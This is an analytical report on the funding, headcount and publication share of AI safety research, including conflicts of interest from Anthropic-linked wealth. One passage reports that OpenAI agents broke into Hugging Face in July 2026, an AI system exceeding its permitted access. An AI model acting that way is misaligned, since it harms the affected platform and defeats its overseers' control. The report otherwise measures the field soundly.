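The 10% payout rate is also doubtful. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, by the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, predicts that AI donors will behave much like earlier rich donors and pay out at rates nearer the minimum. At a 5% rate, $370 billion would provide $18.5 billion a year. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

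The money will also take time to arrive. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Grantmakers then have to decide where the money goes. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work for AI safety. If they distributed $1 billion a year, each would handle $17–33 million on average. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its expansion.

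Still, the expected wealth has already contributed to the 2026 jump in grant commitments. Coefficient says it is expanding so quickly because it thinks transformative AI may arrive soon and because it wants organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donors.

### If AI valuations fall

A projection based on share prices can change quickly. In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion. Eight months later the pledge was worth $112 billion, three times as much. If the company's value returned to $380 billion, the pledge would shrink to about $28 billion, even if every founder kept their promise.

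The public benefit fund is even more sensitive to the share price. It starts with 5% of Anthropic's shares and can receive another 2%, at the board's discretion, each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. If the board granted the extra shares after one such rise, the fund would be worth 2.1 times as much, because it would hold 7% of a company worth 50% more.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, calls independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This describes new funding better than existing funding. Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, and at that rate Good Ventures' $10 billion would last about five years without growth or new donors. A fall in AI shares would hurt Coefficient's plans to expand well before it threatened existing grants.

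The effect of a crash on safety's share depends on how much each side cuts. If donors halved their grants and AI companies cut spending by a third, the share would fall by a quarter. If the companies also halved their spending, the share would stay the same, even though safety research had lost half its grant funding. The share could even rise in the first year or two, because funders would still be paying multi-year grants while companies cancelled new data centres. During those years, laboratories could still lose their next grants.

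Companies may eventually have to slow their spending. By the Turkish count, capital investment used almost all the cash the four large companies generated in the first nine months of 2026. Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times, reports that the four lost nearly $900 billion in combined market value after their latest quarterly results, as investors worried about the cost of AI.

The field has lost a major donor before. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and one of effective altruism's main backers, received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. A charity director told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But several donors who all hold Anthropic shares give a laboratory less protection than donors with unrelated fortunes, because they would all become poorer at once if the company's value fell.

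### Conflicts of interest

Dependence on AI wealth could also influence which research gets done. A donor with shares in an AI company may lose money if researchers find a serious fault in its models, or if their results persuade governments to restrict it. Even if the donor never interferes, researchers who hope for another grant may avoid such research.

AI companies fund some outside research directly. OpenAI is giving £5.6 million of the £27 million for the British government's Alignment Project, about a fifth, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The OECD's method still treats this work as independent, but a count by funding source would exclude OpenAI's share.

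Gifts from individual employees are harder to judge. AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies, has accepted donations from people who work at them. Its founder, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, presents this as evidence that insiders want more accountability, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. He may well be right about these donors, since they are funding scrutiny of their own employers. But an auditor that relied on such gifts would have a reason to keep the donors happy.

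After a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate. Berger told Smith that infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". That support also creates a difficulty, because Redwood's main donors had invested in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. The case shows that a laboratory with philanthropic money can examine a frontier developer's failures, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if the failure were Anthropic's.

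Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation". Its donors Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025, and a spokesperson said they did this to avoid personal gain. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but they haven't named the nonprofit. If it funds AI safety, the amount available for grants still rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

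Coefficient also invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety and biosecurity. It now plans to donate any shares it receives this way to a malaria charity (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). The stated purpose is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work credibly independent by ensuring that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies Coefficient funds. The rule works well for those companies, but it doesn't cover the personal wealth of new donors, the largest of whom will be Anthropic shareholders.

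A safety organisation could go further and refuse all money from AI companies. That would protect it from a company threatening to withdraw support, but to remove the conflict of interest it would also have to refuse money from the companies' founders and employees. At present prices, that would mean turning away the largest new source of philanthropic money in the field.

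## Headcounts: how many people work on safety

McAleese, who also totalled the field's grants for 2024, estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the field grew from about 400 FTEs to 1,100 in three years. It is harder to say whether it kept pace with capabilities research, because his figures are consistent with several growth rates and the size of the capabilities workforce is even less certain.

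### How McAleese counted

McAleese made a list of organisations using web searches and an AI research tool. The technical list has about 70 entries, ranging from Google DeepMind to researchers who work alone. He guessed how many full-time safety staff each organisation had from its team page, LinkedIn presence and published research. At large companies he counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He then plotted the total for every year since 2010 and fitted a curve.

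People at the organisations have corrected some of McAleese's guesses. He estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had 10 technical staff, but one of its researchers put the number at 18. He estimated that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge had 25 non-technical staff, but someone who works there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant to risks from advanced AI.

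Missing organisations are a bigger problem than wrong guesses. The list is likely to omit professors who study safety but don't use the label, as well as many Chinese research groups. The count is best understood as the number of staff at organisations known for AI safety, and it is probably well below the number of people doing the work.

### Three growth rates from the same data

| Comparison | Growth per year | Change in safety's share if capabilities research grows 35% a year |
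|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted to technical staff, 2010–2025 | 21% | Down 10% a year |
| Technical estimates, 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025 | 26% | Down 7% a year |
| Total estimates, 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 | 40% | Up 4% a year |

The fitted curve gives the lowest rate partly because it includes the slow years before 2020. It also understates growth because McAleese gave each organisation its present size for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in every year from its founding in 2010 to 2025. The curve therefore misses growth within organisations and rises only when someone founds a new one.

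The effect is large in the early years. The model gives about 50 technical staff in 2015, but a researcher who was in the field then remembered 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Reaching 600 people in 2025 takes average growth of 28% a year from 50, or 35% from 30. McAleese's 2022 analysis had instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding, which gave growth of 28% a year.

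Comparing the 2022 and 2025 estimates avoids this flaw but overstates growth, because McAleese's 2025 list added some organisations that already existed in 2022. Ten non-technical organisations founded before 2022, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, appear only in the later list and account for about 107 of its 500 non-technical staff. Without them, total growth falls from 40% a year to about 35%.

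The starting figure is also very uncertain. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, a 2023 estimate that reused McAleese's data, put the number of technical staff between 110 and 552, with 90% confidence. Even if the 2025 figure were exactly right, annual growth could be anywhere from 3% to 76%.

No comparable count exists for 2026. One reader extended McAleese's trend to about 1,400 people. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the real number was probably higher because the 2025 count had missed company staff and academics.

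### Comparison with capabilities research

The claim that safety's share of researchers is falling often rests on the 21% figure. One reader of McAleese's analysis compared it with growth of 30–40% a year in capabilities research and concluded that safety was growing more slowly. As evidence, the reader cited OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, a more than threefold increase at both Anthropic and DeepMind, and a doubling in the number of machine-learning papers roughly every two years.

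These figures measure different things. A paper count that doubles every two years grows by 41% a year, which is close to the reader's estimate, but it doesn't measure how many people work in the field. OpenAI's staff grew by an average of 78% a year. Anthropic grew faster in 2023, from 85 people to 300, according to The Information. These company totals include lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, and they come from a few very successful companies, so they are a poor guide to AI research as a whole.

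Using the technical estimates instead of the curve weakens the claim. At 26% a year, technical safety staff still grew more slowly than 30–40%, but the 26% comes from rounded numbers. McAleese's unrounded figures, 277 and 604, give 30%. The total count grew by 35–40%, enough to hold or increase its share, but much of that growth came from policy and advocacy staff, who are not clearly comparable to capabilities researchers.

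The headcounts therefore don't establish that safety is a falling share of AI research. They weakly suggest a falling share for technical researchers, but the uncertainty in the 2022 estimate alone is larger than the difference between the growth rates. The evidence is much stronger that safety researchers have become scarcer relative to the total staff of frontier developers. OpenAI grew eightfold, from 375 employees in February 2023 to about 3,000 in 2025, while the whole safety field grew less than threefold.

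The size of the share is as uncertain as its trend. In 2022 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours suggested that more than 100,000 people worked on AI capabilities. McAleese's count of 300 technical safety researchers would be about 0.3% of that. McAleese thought Todd's figure was far too high, because he would count only people who advance the state of the art, but he didn't offer an alternative.

### Safety staff at four frontier developers

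The best public figure for safety staff at the leading AI companies comes from a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). The companies declined to tell Olson how many people they employed on safety, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to work it out. According to the version of the column in Mint, Glass.ai identified 373 people who worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

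Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It used a broad definition of safety that included security and preventing chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also counted generously, including people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", outsiders who report bugs for a reward, and fellows on temporary contracts.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none supplied a better figure. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams, and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for the company "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. xAI didn't reply.

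The objection has some merit. MATS Research, a nonprofit that trains new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that frontier developers have two kinds of safety job: researchers test new ideas, and engineers build the successful ones into products without making the models worse at other things. Companies often fill the engineering jobs with existing staff, and a search of public profiles could easily miss someone who changed teams within a company.

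But the undercount would have to be very large to change the general picture. Safety staff would make up even 10% of the workforce only if there were about 1,100 of them, three times as many as Glass.ai found with a deliberately generous method. If the companies do employ that many, they could show it by publishing the figure.

The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, and much of the companies' recent hiring is in sales. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If a quarter of the 11,000 employees worked in sales, safety staff would be about 4.5% of the rest. Glass.ai's count covers only one date, so it can't show whether the share is rising or falling.

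### Companies, nonprofits and universities

McAleese's lists include the employer in most cases, so they also provide a rough estimate of *b*, the independent share of safety research. The table covers technical staff only. Its 2025 total leaves out closed organisations and one duplicate entry, and differs slightly from his published 604 because he revised the list.

| Employer | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
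| Frontier developers | 55 (20%) | 90 (15%) |
| Other companies | 26 (9%) | 73 (12%) |
| Government bodies | 0 | 51 (8%) |
| Nonprofits, universities and people working alone | 196 (71%) | 400 (65%) |
| **Total** | **277** | **614** |

Independent researchers doubled in number, but their share of the field fell from 71% to 65%. On these figures, the share went to start-ups such as Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, and to the UK AI Security Institute, which didn't exist in 2022. Frontier developers didn't cause the decline, because their share fell too.

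Of the 400 independent staff in 2025, about 130 worked at universities and 270 at nonprofits. The university figure is probably the more serious undercount, as with the grant records.

The company figures are doubtful as well. McAleese found 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Six months later, Glass.ai found 373 at those three companies and xAI. For Anthropic alone, McAleese counted 40 people and Glass.ai counted 119. Most of the difference must come from the definitions, since Glass.ai included security staff and many others whom McAleese left out.

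Replacing McAleese's 85 with Glass.ai's figure would reduce the independent share in 2025 from 65% to 44%. That comparison is unfair to the independent side, because an equally broad search of universities would find more people there too. Still, these counts are not enough to tell whether most safety researchers work inside or outside the companies.

### Researchers moving into companies

When a safety researcher leaves a university for an AI company, the size of the field stays the same but the independent share falls. If 50 of the 400 independent researchers in the table had moved to frontier developers, that share would have dropped from 65% to 57%. No public data series tracks these moves, so the evidence that researchers have kept leaving since the early departures to DeepMind and OpenAI is limited to individual cases and pay.

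The pay is high. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) reports that OpenAI advertised for a "head of preparedness" at a base salary of up to $555,000 and hired someone from Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Andrea Vallone, who had founded a research team at OpenAI, moved in the opposite direction. Moves between AI companies don't change the independent share.

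Some nonprofits now pay on a similar scale. METR, which tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, has reportedly offered up to $503,000 a year and still struggled to recruit, with a staff of about 35. Few universities could match that. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay about AI research in general, argues against universities competing with technology companies on pay and points out that wage inequality within universities has been growing for decades.

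Training programmes may move more people into companies than poaching does. MATS began as a student project with five fellows and now takes around 100 in each of several cohorts a year. It reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. Hazell quotes Coefficient's chief executive as saying that former fellows make up a significant part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. Donors pay for the training, which appears in grant records as outside funding, but some fellows are later counted as company staff. Outside funding can therefore grow faster than the outside workforce.

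### Why people can't triple as fast as money

Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants more than tripled in 2025. A funder can decide to spend more, but the field also needs trained researchers, or people with time to train them. The people MATS Research interviewed described a shortage of teachers. Many talented beginners want to enter the field, but each senior researcher can supervise only a few before the quality of the work suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations respond by hiring people who need little supervision, usually on the recommendation of someone they trust.

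Some invented numbers show how this limits growth. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers, each supervising three juniors, for a total of 400 people. Its funding triples, which is enough to pay 1,200. If one junior in six becomes senior each year, there will be 150 seniors after a year, who can supervise 450 juniors. The field has grown to 600, half the number it could afford. In general, if the field trains all its own senior staff,

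maximum yearly growth = juniors per senior × share of juniors who become senior each year − share of seniors who leave

With three juniors per senior, one in six juniors promoted each year and no departures, growth is limited to 50% a year. If promotion takes longer, so that only one junior in ten becomes senior each year, the limit falls to 30%. If companies also hire away a tenth of the seniors every year, the limit falls by another ten percentage points, because each senior who leaves had been supervising three juniors.

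The field doesn't seem to be constrained by its supply of beginners. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026, three or four times McAleese's count of the entire technical field a year earlier. Few jobs are open to them. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), a personal project, looked at 69 vacancies at eight safety organisations on 17 June and classed 6%, about four jobs, as accessible to people early in their careers. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small and omits jobs that organisations fill without advertising, but the results fit what the interviewees said.

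Managers could relieve some of the pressure. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck and says good research managers needn't be great researchers. Experienced project managers can learn the job, so it may be quicker to fill than a senior research post. But people drawn to AI safety usually want to do research themselves.

The field can also recruit senior people from outside, which is the best reason to doubt that it must grow slowly. Machine learning has far more experienced researchers than AI safety does, and a professor who changes subject doesn't need six years of training. But organisations have to persuade these people to switch, often in competition with companies that pay more. Recruits from capabilities research would raise safety's share both by adding to the number of safety researchers and by reducing the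 number of capabilities researchers.

A shortage of grantmakers can also delay or block funding. Hazell, who worked as a grantmaker at Coefficient, regularly saw promising proposals turned down or delayed because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, but often ends a recruitment round with fewer hires than it planned. It closed one open call for proposals to give staff more time to look for founders of new organisations, which takes far more work per dollar than reviewing applications.

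Some people in the field doubt that a shortage of grantmakers explains the delay. One objection is that several established groups could each use another $10 million immediately, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes millions with temporary staff who work for only a month or two. Coefficient replies that some of these groups want money from other funders, some have recently received a grant, and others are waiting for a review. The groups waiting for a review support Coefficient's explanation, but the others suggest that a lack of staff is only part of the problem.

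Grantmaking teams have expanded quickly. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical safety team tripled. A team that small can triple by hiring a few good people, but the technical safety field would need 1,200 more people to triple from 600, and many of them would need supervisors the field doesn't yet have. The workforce could still catch up with the funding over several years if the funding lasts, but a one-year jump in grants is a poor guide to how much research that year will produce.

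### What a headcount leaves out

A headcount counts every researcher equally, but their output varies enormously. McAleese looked at six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, and fitted a curve in which about 80 people had written one post, 16 had written two and six had written three. Doubling the number of people at every level would double the number of posts, but adding only beginners would increase it much less. Interviewees told MATS Research that AI tools are widening the gap in output, because senior engineers notice bad AI-written code that juniors often miss.

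Headcounts also don't measure researchers' resources. Two teams of ten count the same even if one has thousands of chips and access to an unreleased model while the other rents a few chips by the hour. For interpretability or tests of the largest models, that difference could matter more than the number of researchers.

Headcounts could still show whether the share has changed if someone counted safety and capabilities researchers by the same definitions in two years. This would be laborious but possible for universities and nonprofits using public information. Counting researchers at frontier developers would require the staff figures that the companies declined to give Olson.

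## Publication counts: how much AI research is about safety

Safety's share of the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Publication counts are more direct evidence of safety's share than grants or headcounts, because the same method can separate safety papers from other AI papers every year. By these counts, safety research has grown faster than AI research overall, and independent safety research almost certainly has too.

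### Three conferences, 2019 to 2026

The conference figures come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a July 2026 study of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used titles and abstracts to classify each paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class centres on frontier models and on misalignment, where a system pursues goals that people did not intend. It excludes much of what the broad definitions include, such as most work on fairness.

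| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

NeurIPS takes place at the end of the year, so the 2026 row covers only the other two conferences. The three have had similar safety shares, so leaving NeurIPS out should make little difference to the 2026 share. The other two conferences alone had a third more safety papers in 2026 than all three had in 2025.

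The 25-fold rise in the share is imprecise because it starts from only nine papers in 2019. If the model had missed another nine that year, the rise would be about 13-fold. The doubling since 2024 is much more reliable because it is based on hundreds of papers a year. The largest jump came in 2024. Papers take months to write and review, so that was probably the first year when most of them could have been written in response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022.

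Four topics account for 73% of the safety papers: interpretability (657 papers), alignment training, which teaches models to behave as people intend (457), adversarial robustness, or resistance to hostile inputs (298), and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its faults (286). Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability overtook it. Tests for dangerous capabilities and research on deception by AI systems barely existed in the early years, and both are still small, with 55 and 34 papers.

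Some topics that safety organisations care about are almost absent. In eight years the conferences accepted nine papers on control, five on model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the fault), three on biological risks and two on the welfare of AI systems. The model that classified the papers gave each one a single topic, so a control paper about monitoring may be counted under monitoring, which has 53. The 26 papers on policy and governance are a poor measure of work in that field, because most of its researchers have little reason to submit to a machine-learning conference.

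### The three ratios on real papers

The team also searched the text of the safety papers for connections to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A paper counted as connected if an author worked for one of them or the acknowledgments credited one. The search covered 954 of the 999 safety papers from 2026, because the team couldn't retrieve the rest.

| | 2019 | 2026 | Change |
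|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers as a share of accepted papers | 0.3% | 8.3% | Up 25 times |
| Linked papers as a share of safety papers | 56% (5 of 9) | 16% (150 of 954) | Down by nearly three-quarters |
| Linked papers as a share of accepted papers | 0.2% | 1.3% | Up 7 times |

As in the invented example at the start, the listed organisations' share of safety research fell while their share of AI research rose. They published far more in 2026 than in 2019, but other researchers increased their safety output even faster.

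The comparison doesn't depend on the nine papers from 2019. About 600 safety papers from all years had a link, including roughly 450 of the 1,329 published before 2026, or a third. By 2026, the linked share of safety papers had halved. Linked papers still rose from about 1.0% to 1.3% of all accepted papers, though this was much less than a sevenfold increase.

However, the 16% doesn't measure how much safety research universities and nonprofits do, because the list includes AI companies and leaves out most university researchers. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the 600 linked papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Some papers may involve more than one of these companies, so between about 370 and 490 involve none of them. A professor who studies safety on a university salary, without a grant from a listed funder, counts as unlinked. The team's search also missed an estimated 10% of affiliations.

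The counts still indicate that independent safety research did not shrink as a share of accepted papers. Suppose universities and nonprofits wrote all nine safety papers in 2019, which gives them the highest possible starting share, 0.33%. They needed 40 papers to match that share in 2026. Their share fell only if companies and governments wrote about 960 of that year's 999 safety papers. That is not credible, because 84% of those 999 papers had no link to anyone on the list, including the three companies above.

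The conditions for a decline are harder to meet when the comparison starts in 2024. Safety's share of AI research doubled between 2024 and 2026, so independent safety research's share fell only if the independent share of safety research halved. Even if all safety research was independent in 2024 and every linked paper in 2026 came from a company, a decline would also require about four in ten of the unlinked papers to come from companies or governments outside the list. That is unlikely, but only an author-by-author count could rule it out.

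The acknowledgments also show how much of this research is missing from the grant records. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder, appears in 120 papers, about 5% of the safety papers. The Long-Term Future Fund appears in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Some authors will have left out a grant or thanked the funder only in an appendix, but most safety research at these conferences seems to be paid for by sources other than specialist donors.

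### A larger count with a broader definition

ETO, the Georgetown project, counts articles across almost all published English-language AI research. It estimated that researchers published about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, around 2% of AI research. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 for 2018–2023, again around 2%.

The two successive figures of 2% don't show that safety's share stalled, because each is an average over six years and the two periods have five years in common. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research grew 121% between 2017 and 2022, while safety research grew 315%. Safety's share in 2022 was therefore about 1.9 times its share in 2017 (4.15/2.21).

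The latest edition covers 2019–2024. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles from American organisations, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The same calculation for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles. So safety's share is about 3%, and rounding in the published percentages could change it only slightly.

| 2019–2024 | Safety articles | Growth | All AI articles | Growth | Safety share |
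|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 261,681 | 35% | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 459,932 | 119% | 1.5% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in both the United States and China. Over the period, its share of AI research rose by about a quarter in the United States and more than doubled in China, where it started lower.

The rise from 2% to 3% between editions is weaker evidence than the growth within each one, because ETO has changed its data. In the 2018–2023 edition, ETO attributed 30% of 45,000 safety articles to American organisations, or about 13,500. The newer edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, when the field was larger, so the American total should have risen, but it fell to 11,829. ETO says its information about authors' employers is now more accurate, which probably explains much of the difference.

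ETO's 2% and the conferences' 8.3% do not form a trend, because the two sources count differently. ETO counts explainability and unwanted bias as safety, while the conference study puts them in other classes. ETO's total also includes far more applied work, including nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine. Over 2019–2024, the six years that both cover, safety's share averages 1.9% at the conferences and about 3% in ETO's data. The conferences' 8.3% is higher than ETO's 2% mainly because it is more recent. Combining the two figures would understate growth at the conferences, because ETO's 2% is well above the conferences' own figures for the same years.

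Both counts rely on software to identify safety research. ETO's staff labelled sample articles by hand, wrote rules based largely on keywords, and kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time. They then trained a model on the labels those rules produced. The model sometimes marks unrelated articles as safety research, so the 3% figure is an estimate.

Both projects also have ties to safety funders. A grant from BlueDot Impact supported the conference study, and ETO belongs to a Georgetown research centre that had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024). The conference team published its code and the model's reason for each classification, so sceptics can check the results.

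### Company and university papers

Companies write a small part of the safety literature under ETO's broad definition. The ten companies with the most safety articles appear on at most 1,800 of the roughly 56,000 articles, or about 3%. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a lot of safety research but aren't in the top ten, possibly in part because they release much of it on their own websites, which bibliographic databases often omit.

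*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) corrected for this by adding papers and research posts from the two companies' websites. It compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, and sorted 9,439 publications on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 1,178 were about safety or reliability, with 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

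That gives the universities 67% of the safety papers. Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also split each paper among its authors' employers. A paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. On that basis the university share is about 64%, close to the 65% that independent researchers had in McAleese's 2025 headcount. The agreement is partly luck, because Strauss and colleagues left out nonprofits, nearly all the world's universities and most companies, and used a wider definition of safety.

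Safety made up 16% of the companies' published research and 12% of the universities', contrary to the common view that companies do capabilities research while academics work on safety. But companies have commercial reasons to keep capabilities research private, which raises safety's share of what they publish. If the five companies had withheld one paper for every three they published, and none of the withheld papers were about safety, safety would make up 12% of their research, the same as at the universities.

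Companies account for a much larger share of citations than of papers. Company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Measured by citations, independent researchers would contribute much less than two-thirds of the total. But citations reflect attention as well as value, and papers from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, get a lot of attention.

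#### Whether companies publish less on safety than they used to

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety*, looked for trends in safety's share of research at three companies. Finke used a language model to estimate, from titles, how likely each of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers was to be about safety, then fitted a curve to each company's results. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

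The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, who suggested that the company's product teams might have begun to publish more. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website for its alignment research, which Finke hadn't searched. Finke accepted the point and planned a second version. Until someone adds the missing posts, the result is very weak evidence about Anthropic.

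According to another comment on Finke's study, frontier developers rarely publish research that improves their best models, but they do publish work in other sciences. Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of it, so its safety share looks low partly because it works on subjects that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly leave alone. Safety's share of research on frontier language models would be a more useful figure, but counting more papers wouldn't reveal it because much of that research is secret.

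#### Topics that companies neglect

Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers, not just those about safety, for words connected with risks in everyday use. The universities published 2.3 times as many papers as the companies, so a higher ratio on a topic means that the companies gave it less attention relative to their total output than the universities did.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Ratio |
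|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Companies came closest to universities in research on errors, which customers notice and complain about, and were furthest behind on misinformation and medicine. None of the papers on persuasion and related behaviour dealt with people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them. Research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from universities, while companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release.

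Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product risks lawsuits and regulation. They also blame a focus on existential risk, which directs attention to the model and away from the people using it. A simpler possible explanation is that companies study such harms privately, and the keyword search can't distinguish between these explanations. The search will also have missed papers that used other words.

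About 6% of universities' generative AI papers touched on any of these topics, compared with 4% of the companies' papers. The universities' share is low partly because the records of how people use a chatbot belong to the company that runs it, and more funding would not give university researchers access to them.

*Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* also found gaps in more technical subjects, with few or no company papers on model organisms, on safety in systems of several AI agents, or on designs meant to be safe from the start. It predicted that companies would gain little incentive to do this work. The conference counts suggest that researchers outside companies have only partly filled these gaps, with five papers on model organisms and 45 on multi-agent safety.

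### China

Publication counts show that China has independent safety research that is nearly absent from grant records because other money pays for it. Tsinghua University (588 articles) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494) rank second and third in the world on ETO's list, behind Carnegie Mellon University. Both figures are undercounts because the data omit articles published only in Chinese.

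The total is much smaller under a narrow definition. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier model safety over six months. That rate is equivalent to about 180 papers a year, compared with an average of 1,100 in ETO's broader data. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial part of the papers Concordia counted.

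Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed institute, is one of the most productive, accounting for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology. It also builds its own models, so it is neither a university nor a nonprofit devoted to safety. ChinaTalk reports that China's independent safety organisations have "basically no money", partly because the law restricts foreign funding and steers charities towards causes the state approves. Graduates who want to work on safety outside a university or state institute have very few job options. The independent share of safety research in China could therefore be high because of the universities, while nonprofits contribute almost nothing.

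### What papers leave out

If companies withhold capabilities research but keep publishing safety research, safety's share of publications rises even if no more safety research is done. Strauss and colleagues found signs that AI publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cited reports that the company was holding work back for competitive reasons.

This can't explain the conference trend, however. For safety's share in 2026 to be no higher than in 2024, the 2026 total would need about 12,000 more papers. The five companies that Strauss and colleagues studied published only about 1,500 on generative AI in more than five years, after dividing the credit for shared papers. Secrecy matters more when measuring effort than when counting papers, because a single unpublished training run may use more staff and computing power than hundreds of conference papers but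 doesn't appear in publication counts.

Safety researchers also publish in places that these studies don't cover. The conference study excludes workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which its team says account for a large part of safety work. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of respondents called the Alignment Forum their main outlet. The omission makes the field look smaller, especially its nonprofits, whose researchers have less need than professors for conference papers to get promoted.

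Counting conference papers may also exaggerate growth. If a group that used to write forum posts starts submitting the same research to ICML, safety's share of conference papers rises even though the group is doing no more research than before. The team therefore says its results measure how far safety has become part of mainstream AI research, not how large the safety field is.

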